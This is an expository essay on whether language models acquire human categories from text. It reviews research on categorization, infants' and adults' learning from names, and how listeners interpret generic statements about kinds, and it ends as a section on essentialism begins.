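# Language and testimony as a source of human categories in people and in models trained on text

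## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

A category is a group of things that someone treats as alike for some purpose, such as dogs, tools or debts. People learn many of their categories from language. Language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, learn from text that people wrote using those categories. Researchers in psychology and machine learning want to know whether the models acquire human categories too, and in what sense.

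A whale is shaped like a fish and lives in water, so a child who goes by looks will call it a fish. Then her father tells her that it isn't one. She has never dissected a whale or watched one nurse a calf, but she accepts the correction as testimony, which is information a person accepts because someone said or wrote it. She may then expect things of whales that no picture would have suggested, such as that they come up for air. A model trained only on text has never seen a whale, so everything it learns about them comes from people's words. Some sentences in its training text state that whales are not fish, and in many more, people take this for granted as they write about whales and their calves.

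Does such a model divide up the animals the way the writers did? If so, does the division appear only in the words it produces, or also in its internal workings and in how it handles something new? Here, "inheritance" means a learner's acquisition of human categories from human language. People write with the categories they have, so their text carries those categories, both in its vocabulary and in the pattern of what they say about which things. A model that learns to predict this text acquires the categories too, even if it would have divided up the world differently by itself.

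To test this claim, we need a clearer idea of what categories are useful for and what happens inside a model.

### What a category does

In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch says that putting a thing in a category means treating it as equivalent to the other members for the purpose at hand, and as different from things outside it. She gives two reasons why people have the categories they do. The first is that a creature wants "maximum information with the least cognitive effort", so it ignores differences that don't matter to it. The second is that certain features tend to occur together. Wings occur with feathers far more often than with fur, so anyone who notices the feathers can predict the wings.

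Rosch measures how well a feature points to a category by its cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to the category given that it has the feature:

cue validity of feathers for "bird" = P(bird | feathers)

The value rises the more often birds have feathers and falls the more often other things have them. A category's score is the sum of the values for all its features. "Chair" scores higher than "furniture", whose members have little in common, and higher than "kitchen chair", which shares nearly all its features with other chairs.

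If wings and feathers really do occur together, a learner might arrive at the category "bird" without learning anyone's word for it, so its agreement with people about birds would be poor evidence that it got the category from them. However, Rosch herself points out that people may pick out a "wing" as a separate part of the animal partly because they already have the category "bird".

An item's typicality is how good an example of its category people judge it to be. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. In Rosch's account, the best examples have the features most representative of the category's members and least representative of things outside it.

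A category is useful when it lets someone predict what they have not observed. In the standard example, given in *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026), people who hear that robins have sesamoid bones expect sparrows to have them too, but are much less sure about whales. Psychologists use the term property induction for extending a newly learned property from one thing to others, which people do more strongly within a category than across categories. They choose properties like sesamoid bones because few people know anything about them, so participants have to base their answers on how the animals are related.

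*Category-based induction* (Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, 1990) proposed that an inference from one animal to another is stronger when the first animal resembles both the second and the members of the smallest category that contains them. Robins and sparrows look alike, and the smallest familiar category containing both is "bird", which a robin represents well. The inference from robins to whales is weak because the two look different and the smallest familiar category containing both is something like "animal", which includes many creatures that are nothing like a robin. Typicality matters for the same reason. A fact about robins is a better guide to birds in general than a fact about penguins, because more birds resemble robins.

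Members of a category usually look alike, so it is hard to tell whether a person is reasoning from category or from appearance. Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, separated the two by showing four-year-olds a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked like the dolphin. The experimenter called the shark a "fish", told the children that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe while the dolphin pops up for air, and asked what the shark does. Across twenty such sets of pictures, the children followed the label (the word for the category) 68 percent of the time. A separate group, asked the same questions without being told the facts, picked those answers 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When label and appearance favored the same answer, children chose it 88 percent of the time. The label therefore influenced the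 children's answers considerably, but appearance still led some of them to the other answer.

When the property was one like weight, which depends more on an animal's size than on its kind, children followed the label only 49 percent of the time, so on average they did not use the category to infer every kind of property.

Researchers disagree about how these children used the label. The Association for Psychological Science's *To children (but not adults) a rose by any other name* describes a study by Wei Deng and Vladimir Sloutsky. They hold that young children treat a label as one more feature of an object, like its scales, and that a more striking feature can overrule it.

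### Causal variables

Which category to use when predicting what else has a property depends on how the property spreads. If robins turn out to carry a new gene, sparrows are more likely than cats to carry it too. But if robins carry a new parasite, the cats that eat them may be more likely to have it than sparrows are. Someone who reasons this way is using categories to support claims about causes.

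A causal variable is a quantity or grouping used in statements of cause and effect, such as "storm" or "infection". These variables are not already marked out in the world. For example, weather stations on a coast might log wind speed, air pressure and rainfall every minute. None of the readings is labelled "storm", so somebody has to decide which stretches of readings to group together, and there are many ways to do it.

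Suppose a forecaster calls any day with very high wind or very heavy rain a storm. One year has ten storms. Six are wet, and each of the six floods the town; the other four are dry gales that bring down trees. "Storms cause floods" holds six times in ten. The next year also has ten storms, but only two are wet, so the statement holds two times in ten. Rain causes floods in the same way as before, but the category "storm" combines days with different effects, and the proportion of wet days has fallen. If the forecaster regroups the same readings into "heavy rain" and "high wind", the rules that heavy rain floods the town and high wind fells trees are both stable.

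"Storm" may still be a useful category. An insurer who pays for both floods and fallen trees, or a harbour master deciding whether to close the port, may do better with the coarser grouping. The same fine-grained data supports several sets of causal variables, and the best set depends on what someone wants to predict or change.

There is more freedom in how to group things than there seems to be. A robin, a sparrow and a whale can be grouped in eight ways, counting the empty grouping. The robin and the sparrow are together in two of them (once with the whale, once without), and so are the robin and the whale. With n things, any pair shares exactly 2^(n−2) groupings, so counting shared groupings can never make a robin more like a sparrow than like a whale. Some groupings have to matter more than others, and that weighting has to come from the learner's senses, its needs, the way features occur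 together in the world, or the language it learns from. Inheritance is about the last of these, and it is hard to test for because the others often favour the same groupings.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Given "A whale is not a", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the token that actually came next would have been a little more probable. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. If the next token was "fish" and the network gave it a probability of 0.25, the error is 1.39 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.69. Training repeats this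 process over an enormous quantity of text.

Nothing in this procedure specifies categories. If a model has them, it has them because they help with prediction. They might help because a network that processes "sparrow" much as it processes "robin" can use what it learned from sentences about one to predict sentences about the other.

The network represents each word or item as a long list of numbers, called its embedding. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took embeddings from both the input layer, where a word has the same numbers in every sentence, and deeper layers, where the numbers also depend on the surrounding words.

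To compare two embeddings, researchers commonly use cosine similarity. Think of each list as an arrow; the measure is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. One multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Arrows that point the same way score 1 and arrows at right angles score 0. In a made-up example with two-number embeddings, robin is (4, 1), sparrow is (3, 1) and whale is (1, 4). Robin and sparrow score 13/√170, or about 0.997, while robin and whale score 8/17, or about 0.47. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of entries.

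Most models that people use are first trained to predict ordinary text and then trained further, mainly in two ways. In fine-tuning, developers continue the same kind of prediction on a smaller body of text they have chosen, such as examples of helpful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Fine-tuning text usually comes from people, or from models that learned from people, so the model can inherit human categories from it. But a reward for a program that runs, or for a proof that passes a check, does not depend on how the model divides up the problem while solving it.

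### Three depths of inheritance

A cook may know that a tomato is a fruit, and say so in a quiz, but still shelve it with the cucumbers and use it when a recipe calls for a vegetable. She applies the botanist's word correctly but doesn't think with the botanist's category, at least in the kitchen. Models could be like this too, so it helps to separate three things that "having human categories" might mean.

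*Agreement in use* means that the learner applies category words to the same things that people apply them to. A model would show it by correctly classifying animals that people seldom mention when discussing what counts as a fish, such as by counting a seahorse as a fish but not a manatee or a sea snake. Completing "A whale is not a" with "fish" would not show it, because the model could be repeating a sentence that appears many times in its training text.

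*Agreement in organisation* means that the learner's internal similarities and groupings match those found in people. Shani and colleagues tested more than forty models for this, using 1,049 items from 34 categories that psychologists had studied with human subjects in the 1970s. They grouped the embeddings with a standard clustering procedure that didn't use the human categories, then measured how closely the clusters matched those categories. Every model did better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the average was about 0.45 for input-layer embeddings and about 0.55 in the best of the deeper layers.

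The models' embeddings match human categories fairly well but human judgments of typicality poorly. Shani and colleagues took the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared it with how typical people had judged the item to be. For most models the correlation was below 0.2, though similarity to the category's name is only one way a network might encode typicality. If a model writes that robins are more typical birds than penguins, this is evidence about how it uses words, not how it organises categories, because people have written that sentence and the model can repeat it.

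*Reliance*, the most demanding of the three, means that the learner uses the human categories to generalise, plan and solve new problems, and keeps them under further training. Property induction is a natural test, provided that the property is new to the model. Sobotka and colleagues built such a test with nonsense words, so that no model could have met the facts before. They mixed sentences about eight invented entities into ordinary training text. No sentence named a group, and the entities fell into groups only because some shared more properties than others. Other sentences in the mix gave a further property to one entity only. For that entity's closest relative, the models came to treat this property as more likely than the properties of entities in other groups.

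When Sobotka and colleagues stopped supplying the invented sentences and trained on ordinary text alone, this pattern faded within a few hundred training steps, along with the memorised facts. By the definition above, that is a failure of reliance, because the grouping guided generalisation but did not last. The test is also harsh, because nothing in the later text reinforced the eight nonsense words, whereas people keep writing about real categories such as birds.

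In the coast example, a different test is to give a model the raw station readings and reward it for reducing flood damage. If the model works with storms, seasons and rivers, even where another grouping would have served as well, it is relying on human categories. If it plans with some combination of pressure and wind readings that no language has a word for, it is not relying on human categories for this problem, however well it can talk about storms.

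## Experiments on names and category learning

A name is the smallest piece of language that could pass on a category. To test whether names do this, psychologists show two groups of learners the same objects and give only one group a name for them. If the groups then divide up the objects differently, the name caused the difference.

### Testing what an infant has grouped together

Infants cannot sort pictures into piles, but they tend to look longer at something new than at something familiar. Researchers have built a method on this tendency, which Westermann and Mareschal (2014), in *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization*, describe. During familiarisation, the infant sees several members of one category in turn, such as eight different dinosaurs for about five seconds each. Then two pictures appear side by side, and the infant has seen neither of them before. One is a ninth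 dinosaur and the other is a fish. The researcher records how long the infant looks at each and works out a novelty preference:

novelty preference = time on fish / (time on fish + time on new dinosaur)

An infant who looks at the fish for six seconds and at the dinosaur for four scores 0.6, and a score of 0.5 means no preference. If a group of infants scores reliably above 0.5, they have treated the ninth dinosaur as the same kind of thing as the earlier ones and the fish as something different. The result concerns only that comparison, and the same infants might have grouped a crocodile with the dinosaurs.

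Experimenters vary what infants hear during familiarisation. Waxman and Markow ran the best-known early version in 1995, using toys with infants of 12 to 13 months. According to the summary in *Labels Direct Infants’ Attention to Commonalities during Novel Category Learning* (Althaus and Mareschal, 2014), some infants heard a naming phrase such as "Look, an avi!" and others heard "Look what's here!" When the test compared cows with dinosaurs, infants succeeded without a name, and hearing one did not improve their performance. When it compared animals with vehicles, only infants who had heard the name reliably preferred the toy from the other category. Animals in general have much less in common than cows do, so the name helped when the toys' appearance was less of a guide.

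Later studies added tones as a third kind of sound. Infants aged 6 to 15 months looked at dinosaurs, for example, while they heard "Look, it's a toma!", "Look at this!" or a sequence of tones. Only those who heard the name later looked longer at a fish.

Westermann and Mareschal point out a problem with this result. Infants can form categories of animals in silence, some of them at two months, so it is odd that the infants who heard tones failed. Robinson and Sloutsky suggested that any sound distracts infants from the pictures, and that unfamiliar sounds distract them more than speech does. In their own experiment, 12-month-olds who saw a series of cats in silence came to prefer a bear, while those who heard names or strange sounds with the cats did not. If they are right, the names in the earlier studies didn't help infants form categories, but interfered less than the tones did.

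Althaus and Mareschal therefore included a silent group. They showed 50 infants aged 12 months and 54 aged 8 months invented objects called "timbos". Each timbo had a fluffy ball that hardly varied, and a claw and a shell that varied a good deal. At test, the object outside the category had a piece of plant in place of the claw or the shell. Speech helped the 12-month-olds form the category, which is the opposite of what Robinson and Sloutsky's explanation predicts. However, "Look at this!" helped as much as "Look at the timbo!", so this part of the experiment does not show that names play a special role. Non-linguistic sounds did not help, and neither phrase helped the 8-month-olds.

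Other studies found that infants can use sounds that are not words to form categories, as long as they interpret the sounds as communication. Pomiechowska, Takács and colleagues (2024) write in *The nature of label-induced categories* that infants can use the calls of other primates this way in their first four months. Older infants can even use beeps if they have watched one adult reply to another in beeps.

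### Names that merge and split categories

In the better experiments, researchers name objects for all the infants and vary only which objects share a name. Every infant then hears about the same amount of speech, so distraction cannot explain differences between infants.

In 2008, Plunkett, Hu and Cohen tested 10-month-olds with a set of pictures that infants divided into two groups when they saw them in silence. When every picture came with the same name, the infants formed a single category instead. When each group had its own name, the infants did not merge them. Althaus and Mareschal also summarise this study.

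Names can also lead infants to divide a set of objects they would otherwise treat as one category. Westermann and Mareschal describe an experiment in which 10-month-olds saw eight cartoon animals that changed by small steps from one form into another. The infants treated the animals as one category when they saw them in silence or heard one name for all eight. When half the animals had one name and half had another, the infants split the series into two categories where the names changed.

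Looking times show only that an infant has grouped some objects. *Distinct Labels Attenuate 15-Month-Olds’ Attention to Shape in an Inductive Inference Task* (Graham, Keates and colleagues, 2013) tested whether names also affect what infants expect an object to do. An experimenter showed a 15-month-old a toy that made a noise when someone squeezed, tapped or shook it, and called it by a made-up name such as "blick". She then handed over a second toy that she had secretly disabled. An infant who expects the second toy to squeak will squeeze it and keep squeezing when nothing happens, so the number of squeezes measures the expectation.

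Eighteen infants heard the second toy called a "blick", like the first, and tried the action on it whether or not the two toys had the same shape. The other 18 heard it called a "wug" and tried the action less, even when the shapes matched. These infants treated similar objects with different names as different kinds of thing. But the experimenter had also told them that the second toy was "not a blick", so the new name was not their only evidence.

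The effect of names depends on the child's age. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, 13-month-olds ignored a difference in names and went by the objects' appearance. By 24 months, children told that a cat-like animal is a "dog" expect it to eat bones. Gelman and Markman's four-year-olds similarly went by the word "fish" rather than the shark's appearance.

### What a name does for the learner

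Psychologists have three main explanations of these results. One is that names are "invitations to form categories", as Waxman and Markow put it. When an infant hears one word for several things, she looks for what they have in common and builds the category from the features she finds.

On Sloutsky's rival view, a name is one more feature of an object, so two objects are more alike if both are called "toma", just as they are if both are red.

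On the remaining account, a name is a symbol that stands for the category itself, so a child can learn that an object is a "toma" before she learns what tomas have in common.

The invitation account predicts that infants who hear a name will look more at the parts the objects share. Althaus and Mareschal tested this by tracking infants' eyes. Only the infants who heard "timbo" looked quickly at the ball, the part that stayed nearly the same from one object to the next. They did so in the first second after a picture appeared, just before they heard the word, so they must have carried the habit over from earlier pictures.

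Althaus and Plunkett (2015), in *Categorization in infancy*, followed this up with 58 infants aged about 12 months. Each object was a leaf and a shell joined by a pipe cleaner. The leaves were all very similar, while the shells varied. Half the infants saw the objects in silence, and half heard the word "timbo" with each one. Both groups learned the category. When the test object from outside the category had the wrong kind of leaf, the average novelty preference was 0.60 in silence and 0.61 with the name. When it had the wrong kind of shell, the averages were 0.60 and 0.64.

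The infants reached this result in different ways. For those who learned in silence, looking depended only on how much each part varied. Among those who heard the name, success at test was associated with looking at the leaves, and their interest in the common parts continued during the test, when nobody was speaking. When shown the wrong shell, 21 of the 29 infants who had heard the name looked at the outsider first, compared with 7 of the 27 who had learned in silence.

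This is good evidence that a name changes what infants attend to, but not every measure showed the effect. Both groups spent the same share of their time, about a third, looking at the leaves. The later experiment also did not reproduce the main finding of the 2014 experiment, the quick early glance at the common part. Althaus and Plunkett think this is because the parts of their new objects were more alike. The evidence for the invitation account therefore comes from different measures in different experiments, and in the later one from a correlation within a group of 29 infants.

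The best-known evidence that names act as features comes from an experiment by Sloutsky and Fisher, which Westermann and Mareschal describe. Four- and five-year-olds saw a target picture and two others, one of which looked more like the target. When the target shared a name with the less similar picture, the children judged that picture to be more like the target. If a name were only a marker for a category, it should not affect how similar two pictures seem.

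Westermann and Mareschal built a small neural network that casts doubt on this last step. The network learns to reproduce a description of an object after passing it through a middle layer with fewer units than the description has entries. Because the layer is too small to copy everything, the network has to pick up regularities. Objects with similar features therefore come to produce similar activity in the middle layer. Westermann and Mareschal then attached separate units for names to this layer, instead of listing the name among the object's features. Objects that looked different but shared a name still came to produce more similar activity there. A name can increase similarity without being a feature, so the children's judgments fit either account. The simulation is also an early, very small example of names changing a network's internal organisation.

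Children are selective about names, which is harder for the feature account to explain. Graham and colleagues review an experiment in which 16-month-olds used a new word to guide their inferences when a live speaker said it as a noun in a phrase that named the object, but not when it was an adjective, came on its own or came from a recording (although recorded names were enough to affect looking in the timbo experiments). In another experiment, four-year-olds put two dissimilar objects in one category when the objects shared a noun, but not when they shared an adjective or a sticker, even though a sticker is as much a common feature as a sound is. Sloutsky could answer that children give nouns more weight than stickers, but he would need to explain why, and the obvious reason is that nouns name kinds of things.

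Pomiechowska and colleagues tested directly whether infants treat names as symbols. In a live teaching session, nine-month-olds learned names for unfamiliar objects that had no visible features in common, so only the names could group them. The infants then saw pictures of four of these objects, three from one named category and one from the other, while the researchers recorded their brain activity. Each object appeared equally often, so the fourth would seem rare only if the infant had grouped the other three together. The infants' brains responded more strongly to the fourth object, as adults' did.

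Names therefore do more than direct attention to common visible features, because the objects in this experiment had none. The experiment does not rule out every version of the feature account, since the three objects do share the remembered name. Pomiechowska and colleagues leave open whether infants store the word itself or a nonverbal marker. For the inheritance of categories, that question matters less than the fact that infants grouped the objects at all. If names worked only by directing attention to visible features, a learner that never saw the objects could get nothing from them.

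### Whether names help adults learn faster

In *Language is not just for talking*, Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007) tested whether names help people learn categories even when the names add no information. Adults saw pictures of 16 invented aliens and had to learn which ones to approach and which to avoid. After each choice, they found out whether they had been right, and some then also received a nonsense name for the kind of alien they had just seen. The name was redundant because the feedback already showed which kind it was. The people who received names were more accurate in the early rounds, though in experiments like this one, people without names usually catch up eventually. A redundant cue that was not a word, such as a movement of the alien, did not help in the same way.

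Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026), in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, tried to repeat the second experiment from the 2007 paper. They tested adults online to refine the procedure for later use with children. Some participants heard or read names, while others got no name or a nonlinguistic cue. Those given names did not learn faster. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Language is not Just for Talking*, lists this as the only replication of the 2007 paper and records it as failed.

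The atlas leaves out several looser repetitions, most of which found some benefit from names. In *The facilitating effect of redundant linguistic labels on concept formation*, Werner had people steer a diver towards or away from two types of fish. In both of her experiments, people who were given the names "Libach" and "Wonter" learned faster, and they still did better a day later. In *When do labels facilitate category learning in adults?*, Althaus asked 128 adults to sort patches of stripes. Their learning curves were steeper with names, whether the categories were easy or hard to separate. In *Labelling and iconicity facilitate visual categorisation and discrimination*, Scott, Foley and Bozic (2025) showed 100 adults a new alien on every trial, so that nobody could succeed by memorising individual aliens, and names improved their sorting. This experiment also ran online, so online testing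 alone cannot explain why Kaicher and colleagues found no benefit.

Other results are mixed. In *The special role of verbal labels in concept formation*, Werner, Braun and colleagues also used fish and found that names helped during training, but the later test showed only a tendency in favour of names.

In *Labels aid in the more difficult of two category learning tasks*, Mertens and Colunga (2024) had 96 students sort aliens that each had a striped patch for an eye. Half had to sort them by the tilt of the stripes and half by how fine the stripes were. Names sped up learning for tilt but made no difference for fineness. Half of the 48 students assigned to tilt never learned to sort reliably, and the main analysis excluded them, but a looser exclusion rule gave the same pattern.

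In *Labels Facilitate Categorical Perception Effects during Novel Category Learning*, Mertens, Colunga and Kim then used only tilt, because names had helped with tilt before. Of their 41 participants, those given names improved faster, but the two groups did not differ significantly in any single round of training or in overall accuracy.

Names can also slow learning. Mertens and Colunga describe a 2011 experiment by Brojde and colleagues in which people had to sort objects by colour or texture and ignore their shape. Those who received names learned more slowly. In the model that Ivanova and Hofer propose in *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning*, hearing a name leads people to expect a certain sort of category, which speeds up learning if the expectation is right and slows it down if it is wrong. Most names for solid objects refer to categories based on shape, so a name would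 mislead people when only texture matters. It is harder to see why anyone would expect a name to refer to the tilt of stripes rather than their fineness, and Althaus found no such difference between easy and hard categories in a similar task.

It is doubtful that naming a category generally makes it quicker to learn. The closest replication of the original experiment found no effect, and several of the favourable results come from short conference abstracts. Some of the experiments that found a benefit suggest that it depends on the material.

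Learning names for categories may make people slightly better at seeing differences across the boundary between them, even if it doesn't help people learn the categories sooner. Between rounds of training, Mertens, Colunga and Kim briefly showed participants two aliens and asked whether the two were identical. People who had been given names spotted 80 percent of differences in tilt that crossed the category boundary and 76 percent of equally large differences within a category. For people without names, both figures were about 79 percent. The study was small and exploratory, and the difference between the groups was clear in only one of three rounds of testing.

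### Features that already have names

In all these experiments, people learn a new name for the category, but the words they already know could also affect which categories they find. Suppose someone has to sort figures made of one horizontal and one vertical line, and the rule depends on where the lines meet. The rule involves two measurements if it is described by the positions of the lines, but a person who knows the alphabet can just ask whether the figure looks more like a T or an L.

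Zettersten and Lupyan tested this idea in seven experiments in *Finding categories through words*. In the colour experiments, each item was a circle of three coloured slices. The colour of one slice always predicted the category, and the other two did so 75 percent of the time. Some people saw colours that are easy to name, such as red and brown, and others saw colours that are hard to name. The rule was equally simple for both groups, and nobody was given any names.

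The researchers measured how easy a colour is to name from an online survey in which more than 130,000 people had named colours. If N people name a colour, and n₁ of them use one word, n₂ another, and so on, the score is:

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

D is the chance that two people picked at random used the same word. If six people out of ten say "red" and four say "pink", D is (30 + 12)/90, or 0.47. If the other four each choose a different word, D falls to 30/90, or 0.33. The red and brown slices scored about 0.70 and 0.65. The two colours that replaced them in the hard version both scored below 0.06.

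People learned the categories better when the features were easy to name. The table gives the size of this advantage in standard deviations. In two of the experiments, each person learned both kinds of category, so the values are based on differences within a person and are not directly comparable with the others.

| Features | Participants | Advantage for nameable features (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
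| Colours, blue or orange decides | 50 | 1.01 (0.41 to 1.61) |
| Colours, red or brown decides | 50 | 0.62 (0.04 to 1.20) |
| Same colours, each person learns both kinds | 39 | 0.95 (0.57 to 1.33) |
| New colours, each person learns both kinds | 39 | 0.93 (0.55 to 1.30) |
| Abstract shapes, three per item | 48 | 1.12 (0.49 to 1.74) |
| Abstract shapes, two per item | 120 | 0.93 (0.55 to 1.31) |
| Tangram figures, upright or rotated | 119 | 0.46 (0.09 to 0.83) |

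Red and brown may be easier to learn for reasons unrelated to their names. Zettersten and Lupyan therefore chose colours so that the easy-to-name and hard-to-name sets were about equally easy to tell apart, and did the same for some of the shapes. The tangram experiment has the tightest control, because its hard-to-name figures were the easy-to-name ones rotated. It also has the smallest effect, about half the size of most of the others, so some of the advantage in the other experiments may come from differences in the colours and shapes themselves. The tangram effect is still fair-sized, though its interval is wide.

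Zettersten, Bredemann and colleagues (2023), in *Nameability supports rule-based category learning in children and adults*, repeated the red and brown experiment with 90 adults and 97 children aged four to six. The advantage was 1.06 standard deviations for the adults and 0.57 for the children in the last round of training. Children who knew more of the unusual colour words did better on the categories made from those colours. This correlation is what one would expect if the children were using the words to think of possible rules, but a child who knows "mauve" may also differ from other children in many other ways.

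A language could therefore influence someone's categories without anyone naming those categories for them, because a person looking for a rule tries the distinctions they have words for and is slower to find the others. Kaicher and colleagues cast doubt on the claim that names speed up learning in general, but this effect requires only that names lead people to favour some groupings over others. The best evidence that they do comes from the infants who merged or split the same pictures depending on how the pictures were named.

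## Experiments on general statements about kinds

A learner can work out from a name that some things belong together, but not what they have in common. People supply much of that information in generic statements, which describe a kind without stating a quantity, such as "tigers are striped". Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo point out in *When Generic Language does not Promote Psychological Essentialism* that few people in industrialised countries have watched a whale feed. Most have still learned that whales eat plankton, and may teach it to a child in those words.

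Toddlers hear generics fairly often. *Storybooks aren't just for fun* reports Gelman and Tardif's finding that generics made up 4.7 percent of what parents and toddlers said while sharing a picture book, a higher share than when they played with toys. In later work, adults and even five- and six-year-olds used more generics when they played the role of a teacher than when they talked as equals.

### Why no percentage fits

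"Tigers are striped" is true although some tigers are albinos. Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes (2015), in *What a Loaded Generalization*, give harder cases. "Ducks lay eggs" is true and "ducks are female" is not, although there are more female ducks than ducks that lay eggs. "Mosquitos carry West Nile virus" is true although fewer than one mosquito in a hundred carries it. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* gives an opposite example, in which "Germans are right-handed" sounds false although most Germans are right-handed.

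"Most tigers are striped" is true if more than half of all tigers have stripes. No single cut-off works for generics such as "tigers are striped." A cut-off low enough to make "mosquitos carry West Nile virus" true would also make "ducks are female" and "Germans are right-handed" true, though both are false.

Generics are hard to disprove. Someone who says that tigers are striped will not take it back after seeing an albino tiger, and someone who says that a certain nationality is lazy can dismiss a hard-working member of it in the same way. Generics are also easy to accept. Wodak and colleagues recall that the writer James Thurber collected sweeping statements and especially prized "Generals are afraid of their daughters", which came from a woman who had heard one story about one general.

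### Weak evidence and strong conclusions

In 2010 Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman tested whether people accept generics on weaker evidence than they take them to imply. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Some participants read a generic about an invented animal, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", and estimated what percentage of lorches have them. Their estimates averaged about 95 percent. Other participants read that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of lorches have purple feathers, and judged whether the generic was true. The percentages at which each person answered "true" averaged about 70.

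The 70 is the average of the levels at which people answered "true", not the lowest percentage they will accept. A person who answered "true" at all five levels would score 50, even though 10 percent was enough for them. Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal, in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, argue that this way of scoring misled researchers about the word "most". In the 2010 study, people who read a sentence with "most" inferred 78 percent on average, and the average level at which they accepted one was 76.9 percent, so only generics seemed to produce a gap between what people inferred and what they accepted. But someone who accepts "most" at 70 and 90 percent and rejects it at 50 scores 80, even though anything just over half would satisfy them.

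Reuter and colleagues asked one set of people for the minimum percentage that would make a sentence true, and another set for the percentage they would infer from it. In the first experiment, with 114 participants, the inferred figure was about ten percentage points higher than the minimum for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically". Generics showed a difference in the same direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance. In the second experiment, 104 people read about dangerous properties, such as "deadly red feathers", and the gap appeared for generics as well.

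These results count against the idea that generics alone exaggerate. They don't overturn the original finding, because naming a minimum is a different task from judging a sentence. A person asked what share of lorches must have red feathers for "lorches have red feathers" to be true may name a high figure, yet still accept the sentence when someone says it about a population where a third have them. In both sets of experiments, listeners could infer a higher figure than the speaker needed to make the statement. Wodak and colleagues note that even when a careful speaker says "most", listeners often remember the generic.

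Reuter and colleagues consider what would happen if general statements about kinds passed from person to person and the percentage people believed drifted away from the real one. Most of the drift would probably happen at the first telling, since someone who already believes that nearly all lorches have purple feathers cannot raise that estimate much.

Cella and colleagues ran four preregistered studies with 665 participants in total and found the same gap for groups of people. It was as large for invented peoples as for invented animals. They used the older scoring method, so Reuter's criticism also applies to the size of their gap.

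### How a listener might arrive at a percentage

Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, offer a mathematical account of what the listener does. They keep the idea of a cut-off, but suppose that the listener does not know where it is. A generic is true if the prevalence p, the share of the kind that has the property, is above a threshold θ, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A prevalence of 0.95 is above 95 percent of the possible thresholds, while a prevalence of 0.05 is above only 5 percent of them. The listener therefore multiplies the probability of each prevalence by the prevalence itself:

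P(p | generic) ∝ p × P(p)

P(p) is how likely the listener thought prevalence p was before hearing the statement, based on other kinds of things. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a listener who knows nothing about kangaroos hears "kangaroos have spots". Before hearing this, going by other animals, she would have given an 80 percent chance that no kangaroos have spots, a 10 percent chance that one in twenty does, and a 10 percent chance that nineteen in twenty do. Multiplying each chance by the share of kangaroos with spots gives 0, 0.005 and 0.095, which become 0, 0.05 and 0.95 when scaled to add up to 1. She is now almost sure that nearly all kangaroos have spots.

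In this account, the speaker considers what the listener would conclude from the generic. If he knows that only one kangaroo in twenty has spots, the generic would lower the listener's probability for the true proportion from 0.10 to 0.05, so he does better to keep quiet. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that he uses the generic is her probability for the true proportion after hearing it, divided by the sum of her probabilities before and after. Here that is 0.05/0.15, or about 0.33.

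The table applies the same arithmetic to other sentences, again with made-up starting beliefs. For eggs, these are that 60 percent of animal kinds have no egg-layers and that half the members of the other kinds lay eggs. For malaria, they are that 98 percent of kinds have no carriers and that 5 percent of the members of the other kinds carry it.

| Statement | True prevalence | Listener's probability for the truth, before | After hearing the statement | Chance that the speaker uses it |
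|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kangaroos have spots | 5% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Mosquitos carry malaria | 5% | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Robins lay eggs | 50% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Robins are female | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Spotted kangaroos and malarial mosquitos are equally rare in this example, but only the sentence about mosquitos is good. Nobody expects any animal to carry malaria at a high rate, so the listener won't conclude that most mosquitos do. "Robins are female" is useless rather than misleading, because the listener already assumed that half of robins are female. Its middling score fits people's tendency to rate such sentences as neither clearly true nor clearly false.

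In the model, listeners also infer a higher prevalence than speakers need in order to use a generic. If a listener initially considers every prevalence of a property equally likely, the generic serves the speaker better than silence whenever the prevalence is above one half. But a listener who hears the generic expects a prevalence of two thirds on average.

Tessler and Goodman treat prevalence as a person's prediction about the next member of the kind, which may differ from the proportion among members so far. In an example they take from the linguist Ariel Cohen, "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" would sound false even if all nine US justices had them, because nobody would predict that the next justice will have one.

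A model like this could fit almost anything if its builders were free to choose the starting beliefs. Tessler and Goodman measured those beliefs for familiar animals, and the model's predictions closely matched people's judgments. In another experiment, they changed participants' expectations about the effects of invented herbs, and this changed how readily participants endorsed sentences such as "Herb X makes wugs sleepy". If the account is right, a generic is informative only to someone who already knows a lot about other kinds. A learner who did not know how rare malaria is among animals could conclude from the sentence about mosquitos that nearly every mosquito carries it.

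### The Zarpies

A listener may conclude more from a generic statement about a kind than from a percentage. Many psychologists think people tend toward essentialism, the belief that members of a category share a hidden nature that causes their visible features. Someone who thinks of tigers this way expects a tiger cub raised by lions to grow stripes and hunt like a tiger.

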